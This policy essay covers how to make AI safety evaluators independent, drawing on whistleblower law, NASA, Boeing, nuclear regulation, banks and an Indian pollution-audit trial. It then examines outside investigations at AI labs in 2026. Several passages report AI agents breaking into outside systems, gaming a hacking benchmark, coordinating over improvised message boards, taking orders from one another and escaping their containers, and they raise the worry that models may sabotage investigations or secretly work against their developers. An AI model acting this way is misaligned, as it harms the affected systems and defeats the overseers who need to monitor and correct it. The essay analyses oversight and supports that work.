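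The evidence for rewards is stronger. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Such claims are common in healthcare, where Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in their sample, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from those industries in other ways, but *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tests the effect of rewards more directly, using court decisions that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them, so the extra cases do not seem to have been mostly meritless.

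*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing. The rewards did not substantially weaken their other motives, although payment might be expected to undermine a sense of duty.

The AI bill offers whistleblowers no rewards, as Legal 500 notes. An evaluator could seek one under the False Claims Act if her company had defrauded the government, for example by selling it a model with invented safety results. Congress could also add rewards like those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

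Such a scheme would work only if the penalties were large. California can fine a company at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53, so even a 30% share would bring a whistleblower $300,000. If she thought she had a 10% chance of getting it, her expected benefit would rise by $30,000 to $80,000, still less than the $100,000 cost. The EU can fine the developer of a powerful general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a 10% share of the maximum fine would be $150 million, although the Directive does not require member states to pay rewards.

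A sum that large might tempt an evaluator to wait for a small breach to become an expensive one, or to go to the authorities with a problem her manager could have fixed quickly. A scheme could discourage this by paying more to people who had reported internally first. It would still reward only reports of violations that led to fines, so an evaluator who stopped a dangerous but lawful test would get nothing.

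## How do other industries keep internal checkers independent?

Whistleblower laws mostly help an evaluator after her employer has punished her. Some industries also arrange checkers' jobs so that the people they check have less power over them. Results have been mixed in spaceflight, aviation, nuclear regulation and banking. A randomised trial with pollution auditors in India provides unusually good evidence.

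### The parts of independence

A checker is independent to the extent that the people whose work she examines cannot control what she finds, whom she tells or what happens as a result.

| Part | What to ask | How the people she checks could keep control |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who hires her, and who can remove her? | They choose someone agreeable, or replace her after an unwelcome finding |
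| Pay and promotion | Who sets her salary and decides on her career? | They rank her below colleagues who caused less trouble |
| Reporting line | Who receives her findings? | Her boss shortens or softens them |
| Access | What can she see? | They give her a summary instead of the raw results |
| Power | Can she block a decision or publish her findings? | They thank her and go ahead |

A checker can have some of these parts without the others. At OpenAI, for example, the board's safety committee has more power than the evaluators, but the evaluators have better access.

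### Two lost space shuttles

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the rockets' joints. The forecast was far below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature at any earlier launch. NASA managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers then met privately. One told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat", and the managers reversed the engineers' advice. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

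The engineers had good access to the data and could argue their case directly to NASA. But their bosses, who depended on NASA for business, could withdraw the recommendation. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the discussion.

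In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the decision to launch grew out of a gradual change in what NASA considered acceptable, and that managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found damage to an O-ring, studied it and found reasons to consider it acceptable, and the flights continued. Each safe return made similar damage seem more normal, until people accepted what they would once have considered alarming. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

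Her account suggests that independence is not enough. The engineers who objected in January had themselves accepted earlier damage. Checkers with secure jobs and their own budgets can still get used to a danger, because they have watched the same series of successes as everyone else. The same could happen at AI companies. If OpenAI published a figure for its limit on how hard its models' reasoning may become to monitor, later changes to that limit would be easier to notice.

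After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission told NASA to create a safety office with its own staff and direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office in 1986, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the office's head did not get direct authority, and safety work still depended on other programmes for money. Government auditors warned in 1990 that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA still had not fixed this when insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during its launch in January 2003.

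Engineers assessing the damage to the space shuttle Columbia asked for pictures of its wing, and managers refused. The engineers had to show that the crew was in danger without the images that could have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had reversed the burden of proof, the same complaint Boisjoly had made 17 years earlier. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts puts the burden of proof on the other side.

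The engineers' doubts also got less attention as they moved up the management chain. The engineers were using a foam-damage model for a piece about 400 times larger than those it was designed for. A slide mentioned the mismatch in its last line, under a title suggesting that the analysis was cautious. A 40-minute briefing at one level became a three-minute item at the next. Worried e-mails from engineers at two NASA centres never reached the managers in charge of the mission. Columbia broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven.

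The investigators also found that NASA had granted 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. More than 36% of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Expiry dates would have forced somebody to justify each waiver again, a simple defence against the drift Vaughan described. An AI company could set an expiry date on every exception to its safety rules.

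### NASA's technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a separate technical authority that alone could grant waivers from technical standards and would independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, according to the text carried by Spaceflight Now. It was to have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost", as NASA quotes the board. Warwick reported that board member Stephen Turcotte put it more briefly: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." In 2002, a task force had suggested that an independent safety group hold one of three "keys" to each launch, so that it could stop any launch. The board thought this imperfect but agreed that such a group needed the power to stop preparations.

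NASA's first attempt came close to this. The chief engineer gave named experts, called warrant holders, authority over particular systems or fields. Their funding came from a shared pool, and they did not report to programme managers. On human safety, they had as much authority as the managers, and headquarters settled disagreements.

In early 2006, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved this authority into NASA's existing engineering departments. Engineers still set the technical requirements for safe operation through a chain of command outside the programmes, but the separate network of warrant holders was being phased out. The move probably kept the experts closer to the work. It also reduced the separation that the investigators had wanted, because the same departments now did the engineering and held authority over it.

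A test came within months, in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. He argued that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station, and the two men accepted that the crew could get home. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove Griffin was right, but he heard the objection in full, answered it and took public responsibility for the decision. Nobody did any of this for the Columbia engineers or for the two OpenAI employees who warned about unmonitored tests.

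### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Commercial aviation, whose redundancy David Robinson wanted AI companies to copy, has had trouble keeping its own checkers independent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few staff to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some Boeing employees approve parts on its behalf. The FAA used to choose many of these employees and deal with them directly, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed them.

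Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

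The committee also obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey of the employees who did this work. In it, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These shares are high for a group whose job was to stand in for a regulator, but they don't show that anyone approved an unsafe part, since people can feel pressure and resist it.

Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each person Boeing selected. Boeing also changed the employees' reporting lines. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the same law found that this change had reduced the opportunities for interference, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings. An AI company that moved its evaluators to a separate department could leave them open to similar retaliation if product managers still contributed to their performance reviews.

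### A formal right to disagree

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a written procedure for staff who disagree with its decisions. An employee submits a "differing professional opinion", and the agency appoints a panel of three people who had no part in the decision, one of them from a list the employee proposes. The panel reports to a senior manager, who rules on the dispute. The employee can appeal and can ask the NRC to publish the records.

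Michael Peck had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. In 2013, he used this procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner proved that important equipment could survive earthquakes on newly studied faults. The panel disagreed, and the NRC rejected his appeal in September 2014, more than a year after he had begun. He did not change the decision, but people who had not made it gave him written reasons that others could later check.

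The NRC has reviewed the procedure several times, including through special panels in 1987, 1990 and 1994. A 2018 internal study of reprisals and the chilling effect at the agency reported that some employees who had raised differing views believed they had suffered for it. A procedure can guarantee that a concern gets an answer, but it can do little to stop colleagues from avoiding the person who raised it. In 2016, seven NRC engineers who were worried about an electrical design flaw at nearly all American reactors bypassed the procedure and petitioned their own agency as private citizens.

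An AI company could easily copy the panel but not the timetable, because a review as long as Peck's would span several model releases. A lab would need a quick ruling before launch, perhaps within three working days, followed by a slower review to check whether the ruling was right. NRC staff also have an advantage over company evaluators, because their employer doesn't earn money when a reactor starts up.

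### Risk officers at banks

Banks face a conflict similar to the one at AI companies, because traders can earn large bonuses from bets that look safe until they fail. A chief risk officer is supposed to restrain the traders. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) measured how much standing these officers had at 72 large American banking companies and tested whether the companies with stronger officers lost less.

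Their index combines six facts about a bank. Four are about the risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether the officer is an executive, whether they are among the five best-paid people, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are about the board's risk committee: whether an independent member has worked in finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average.

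Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. They also had lower tail risk, which is the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days. From 1995 to 2010, the average bank's share price fell 4.7% on those days. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with 5% to 13% lower tail risk, depending on the statistical method, which would reduce the average fall from 4.7% to between 4.4% and 4.1%.

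That difference is modest, and strong risk officers may not have caused all of it, because cautious banks may both take fewer risks and give their risk officers more power. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this: banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following years and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. But after comparing each bank with itself over time and running further tests, they concluded that changing attitudes to risk could not explain the whole relationship.

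A job title alone seems to achieve little. In 1994, 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer, and by 2008 all of them did, but the crisis still happened. Even in 2009, the officer was among the five best-paid people at fewer than half of the banks. Similarly, outsiders can easily see that an AI company has a head of safety, but they would learn more from that person's rank, pay and meetings with the board. The index doesn't measure whether a risk officer could veto a trade.

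### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The evidence from NASA, Boeing and the banks leaves room for other explanations. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested independence directly by changing auditors' working conditions at random in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to hire auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, though the rules included some safeguards. Each audit team needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work as an auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing one properly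 at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the ordinary rules. The reform had four elements:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace the auditor.
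- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

For each pollutant, the bonus scheme calculated

gap = (auditor's reading − college's reading) / standard deviation of the colleges' readings,

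and averaged the gaps into one score for each auditor. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000, so accuracy changed who got the money but not the total cost.

To measure how honest auditors were under the ordinary system, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the other plants without telling the auditors. The difference was especially clear for particulate air pollution, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Ordinary auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, so the plants passed with plausible results.

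| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant | A central fund |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

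The reform cut false passes by about 80%, but it did not make every auditor honest. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a plant as compliant under the reformed rules, when somebody other than the plant chose, paid and checked them. So the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

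The researchers also measured pollution at 408 plants about six months after the last audits and found that it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group raise the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the highest readings.

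The share of pollution readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them still exceeded the limits. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution where plants expected the regulator to act on the results.

The trial cannot show which of the four elements mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all four. Reported pollution in that group rose sharply when the bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus mattered. The researchers also argue that the elements depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency, even if someone repeated a few of their readings. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve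 pollution regulation in India*, the researchers promoted their findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Gujarat adopted a version of the reform in 2015.

Repeating readings would be the easiest element for an AI company to adopt. Suppose a second team reran a random fifth of the safety tests without notice. If an evaluator made one result look better than it was, there would be an 80% chance that nobody reran that test. If she did it ten times, the chance that nobody reran any of those tests would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A manager who wanted flattering results would know this too, and an honest evaluator could refuse by pointing out that somebody might rerun the test.

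The bonus would be harder for AI labs to copy. A pollution reading has a right answer, so paying for agreement between two readings rewards accuracy. Evaluators also make judgements, such as whether a strange transcript is a warning sign. If a lab paid them for agreeing with a second evaluator, they might leave out observations that nobody else would have made. A lab could avoid this by basing the bonus only on scores that someone else can reproduce.

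### Internal audit at an AI company

Internal audit teams are common in finance and at listed companies. They examine whether the company's controls work and report to the board, not to the executives. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that AI companies should have such teams too, and found no public sign that any leading developer did.

The proposal builds on the Three Lines Model, a widely used way to divide responsibility for risk. Staff who make the product are responsible for its risks, and risk specialists support and challenge them. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs properly. Most evaluators at AI companies resemble the risk specialists, so an internal auditor would not replace them. If a chief risk officer told the board that a model was safe enough, the head of internal audit would tell the board how far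 to trust that statement.

Without auditors, part-time directors depend on what executives choose to tell them. Schuett suggests that auditors could ask why the company had not tested for a particular danger, attend the meetings where staff interpret results, and check whether the company was following its own safety framework. Auditors could also receive confidential reports from worried employees and take them to the board. The two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about poor monitoring could then have gone to the auditors after the executives refused.

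An auditor could also check whether caveats reach the decision-makers, since the Columbia engineers' caveats did not. She could pick ten findings at random from a release and trace each one from the transcripts to the final recommendation. If each finding had one caveat and 30% of caveats were lost, she would have a 97% chance of catching at least one loss (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If only 2% were lost, her chance would be 18%, so she should also check the most serious findings.

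*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an internal audit team could review the tests of the model itself, the systems around the model (such as access controls and monitoring), or the way the company makes decisions. Reviews of model tests provide the most information about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce experts and go out of date fastest. Reviews of decision-making are cheaper and stay valid for longer. According to figures the paper cites, major models came out about every 110 days, so a team that did one audit a year could miss three releases.

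Some see advantages in a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. The company could let its own auditors see the most sensitive material and show the specialists less. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies some reason to consider this, because signatories must make somebody responsible for checking that their management of severe risks is adequate, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The code does not require a separate audit team.

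The New York Stock Exchange, unlike Nasdaq, requires companies to have an internal audit team within a year of listing, so Anthropic or OpenAI would need one if it listed there. But a team created to meet this rule might spend nearly all its time on financial controls unless the board told it to examine safety as well.

Schuett admits that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, that audits would slow releases, and that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. There was also no established method for auditing an AI company's safety work. He sees these problems as reasons to design the team carefully and keep outside checks as well. That seems right, but a weak audit team could do harm by giving directors confidence in tests that nobody had properly examined.

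### Where the comparisons fail

AI companies have much weaker standards for what counts as safe. The colleges in Gujarat could compare a reading with a legal limit that neither the plant nor the auditor had set. OpenAI set its own provisional thresholds for Critical biological danger, so an auditor could confirm that the company had applied them correctly and still not know whether they were low enough. Companies also revise their safety policies so often that an auditor might have to check decisions against rules that had changed since the tests began.

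Detailed standards are not enough. NASA and Boeing had thousands of pages of them, but NASA granted itself waivers and Boeing employees did not pass on a worrying result. AI companies can copy these industries' practice of having somebody outside the programme approve each exception.

AI companies also have few outside regulators who act on bad results. In the year before the Gujarat trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at least once to about 10% of the plants studied, so an honest audit could be expensive for a dirty plant. No AI regulator has a comparable record, and California's fines would be small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Better incentives for evaluators might therefore make their reports more honest, as they did in Gujarat, but the models might not become much safer unless executives themselves impose consequences for bad results.

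It would also be harder to learn whether a reform had worked. Researchers could compare 72 banks because share prices reflect losses every day, and they could compare 473 plants because anyone with the right equipment can measure pollution. There are only a handful of leading AI companies, and the disasters that most worry their evaluators have not happened, so a company with a very independent team and one with a very weak team could have equally clean records for years.

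There may also be too few qualified people to keep checkers separate from the people they check. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, enough for random assignment to break up comfortable relationships. An AI company might have three people who understand a particular biological test. They probably know the researchers who trained the model, and all of them may own shares in the company.

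These difficulties matter much less when a safety control either works or doesn't, because an auditor can check whether a monitor is switched on without a theory of AI danger. In the spring of 2026, an internal auditor could have asked OpenAI for a list of its hacking tests and checked which ones had working monitors. The auditor would have reported the results to the board, and the executives who wanted to keep to the schedule would have had to explain the gaps.

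## Can outside evaluators working inside the company help?

An internal auditor still works for the company she checks. In 2026, AI companies tried or promised an alternative in which outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. These evaluators could read internal records and talk to staff as well as test the model.

### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented case followed the Hugging Face breach. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had urged AI companies to let independent researchers lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three researchers study how its agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who joined them under contract.

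Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their working conditions in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Their first report raised questions about how the company had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. Their second report noted that the data were still incomplete, so OpenAI invited them a third time and gave them a broader set. The collection of agent transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300, evidently in part because the researchers had stated plainly what was missing.

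The three could read the agents' unedited reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

The evaluators had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of one million tokens each would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years.

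The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt expects the problem to get worse, because he thinks future models may try to sabotage such an investigation.

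### What they learned about OpenAI

The investigation revealed much more about the agents than about the company. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, its own inquiry and its planned repairs. They also left out whether the incident was part of a broader pattern and how training had produced the behaviour, two questions that METR had wanted such investigations to answer. OpenAI set the period covered as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

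Some facts about OpenAI's practices came out anyway. The company had run its agents on a benchmark whose makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into in the intended way. This pushed the agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI also let the agents share a software store that was not designed to keep users apart. Its transcripts did not record when each action happened, and the company said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct this.

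The investigators heard leads from staff that they could not pursue. Several researchers told them that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another. Checking that explanation was outside the investigation's scope, but an evaluator with an employee's freedom could have spent the next morning on it.

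OpenAI also had considerable control over publication. It could remove any non-public information, although it had agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. Its feedback also led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. But the three investigators could tell readers if OpenAI had removed something important without agreeing on how to describe it. Their statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it, makes the published version considerably more trustworthy.

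### Promises in September

Anthropic then pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators, with "employee-like access".

On 22 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives a company time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that executives ignored a warning.

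A week later, the heads of several leading companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It committed them to "four layers of controls and audits", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
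- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The signatories included the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it has no legal weight. The evaluator clause does not specify who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see or whether the findings will be public. Similarly, O'Brien and Miller noted in 2023 that some of the voluntary commitments seven companies made to the White House that year called for outside oversight without specifying who would do the auditing.

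### What had arrived by December

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the September promises, because staff there may share anything outside a few excluded categories. As an example of what outside evaluators can reveal, Boise State Public Radio cites a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

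| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | It cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
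| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms give the assessors much more access than a few days with a finished model would. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

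These evaluators still have far less access than employees do. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the access in its six-week pilot, starting in early December, is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

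None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a more serious gap that Mowshowitz points out. OpenAI presents the agreements as supporting its obligations under the accord, whose evaluator clause covers whether controls work as intended. Apollo's study of detection addresses part of that question, and METR may address more if it and OpenAI agree on a second assessment, which would examine the company's monitors. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a longer assessment in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions. That could give outsiders their first systematic view of whether OpenAI's evaluators have influence.

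Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord too, but none seems to have announced a similar arrangement by early December. The published list of signatories includes no Chinese lab.

### An ally for the internal evaluator

Outsiders who don't answer to an internal evaluator's bosses can help her by reaching the same conclusion. METR reviewed a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI doing AI research. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected, for example, that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and wording. An Anthropic employee with the same doubts could have cited METR instead of relying on her own reputation.

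Outside evaluators can also check areas that insiders have stopped checking. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason to invite them. Employees, in turn, tell outside researchers what the researchers are missing, according to Von Arx.

An outside evaluator who is allowed to hear employees' concerns may be especially useful to someone who thinks her manager will ignore her. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and can take disputes over access directly to the committee. If an employee's concern is about the subject Transluce is evaluating, it could therefore reach directors without passing through the executives who dismissed it.

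### Replacement and exposure

A company might respond to outside checks by spending less on its own. Suppose internal evaluators find 70% of serious problems and outsiders find 40%, independently of each other. Together they would find

1 − (0.30 × 0.60) = 82%.

If the company then cut its own team until it found only 50%, the combined figure would drop to 70%, and the outsiders would have added nothing. The real result could be worse, because outsiders leave when their contract ends, while internal staff are there for the next model. No company is publicly known to have made such a cut, and the accord calls for both an internal team and an outside one.

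Contact with outsiders can also put an employee at risk, as the firing of Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the METR investigation, suggested to his colleagues. Apollo's rule on publishing what staff say creates a subtler risk. If only three people know that a monitor was off during a test, and one of them tells Apollo, OpenAI will learn that one of the three has talked when Apollo asks it to confirm this.

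Apollo could protect an employee who has a complaint by finding the relevant record on its own before asking about it. It could also interview everyone on a team of 30 and ask each person the same questions, so that being interviewed wouldn't reveal who had a complaint. OpenAI's list of approved employees makes such broad interviews harder.

### What the outsiders depend on

METR and Transluce do not take payment from OpenAI for these assessments, so they are less exposed to financial pressure than Gujarat's pollution auditors were before the trial there. But they still need free computing power, and the three investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's model in six days.

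Companies have more leverage over outside evaluators through access than through money, because evaluators cannot do their work without access. When METR (2026) published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence that evaluators will sometimes criticise a company they depend on, though harsh criticism of a document may damage goodwill less than a harsh account of executives' conduct.

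OpenAI also approves each person Transluce sends. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are legitimate concerns, but a company could use the same power to keep out its sharpest critics. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms it criticises appear in the assessors' own announcements.

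People and money also move between the labs and their evaluators. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, which works with Anthropic. Someone like him knows where to look and which answers are evasive, but may also go easy on friends or want to return one day. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols that address conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining suggests some independence, but Goodfire has an unusual reason to keep OpenAI happy if OpenAI might still want to buy it.

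Eastland reports that Trump's officials were sceptical of evaluators for another reason: many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to calculate how to do the most good, and its supporters generally favour slowing AI down. Critics can therefore distrust the same evaluator for opposite reasons, as too friendly to the labs or too hostile to AI.

### Should the law require audits?

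When disclosure is voluntary, the company decides what outsiders learn. In a September letter to Anthropic about break-ins by its models, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that the company had not released its logs. Anthropic also had not addressed a question about how many times in the past year its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told The Indian Express that he could not know whether the Hugging Face breach was unprecedented, because companies do not have to report such incidents.

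The available counts support him. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, produced with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control at that company alone. The two counts cover different periods and probably use different definitions, which is also a reason for a common reporting rule.

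Compulsory audits after every serious breach would also let an evaluator such as METR write a harsh report on OpenAI without making the next investigation less likely. They would cover companies that never volunteer for audits, and could give every auditor the same minimum access.

Requiring audits now, before there is an agreed method for them, could fix a weak checklist in law for years. Companies might then hand over only what the checklist specified. It is also hard to require by law the goodwill OpenAI showed when it gave METR's team broader data than it had first offered and let staff talk during a very busy month.

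More auditors would mean more people who could leak a valuable design or misuse a dangerous model. Testing outside the company also carries risks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, after Claude models broke into real systems from third-party testing environments, the company asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

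Under government control, officials who distrust the most experienced evaluators could exclude them or appoint less knowledgeable people who raise fewer objections. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Those agreements give the government technical experience, but testing a model does not show whether its developer ignored an employee's warning.

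The case for a legal requirement is strongest for plain facts, such as whether monitors were running, how many incidents occurred and whether the company followed its published framework. An independent body could choose the auditors and pay them from a fee charged to all large developers, so no lab could pick a lenient one. Exploratory research, such as Apollo's search for secretly disloyal models, could stay voluntary while its methods develop. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work on company premises, as METR's team did, and give the full findings to a regulator while publishing a version without the sensitive details.
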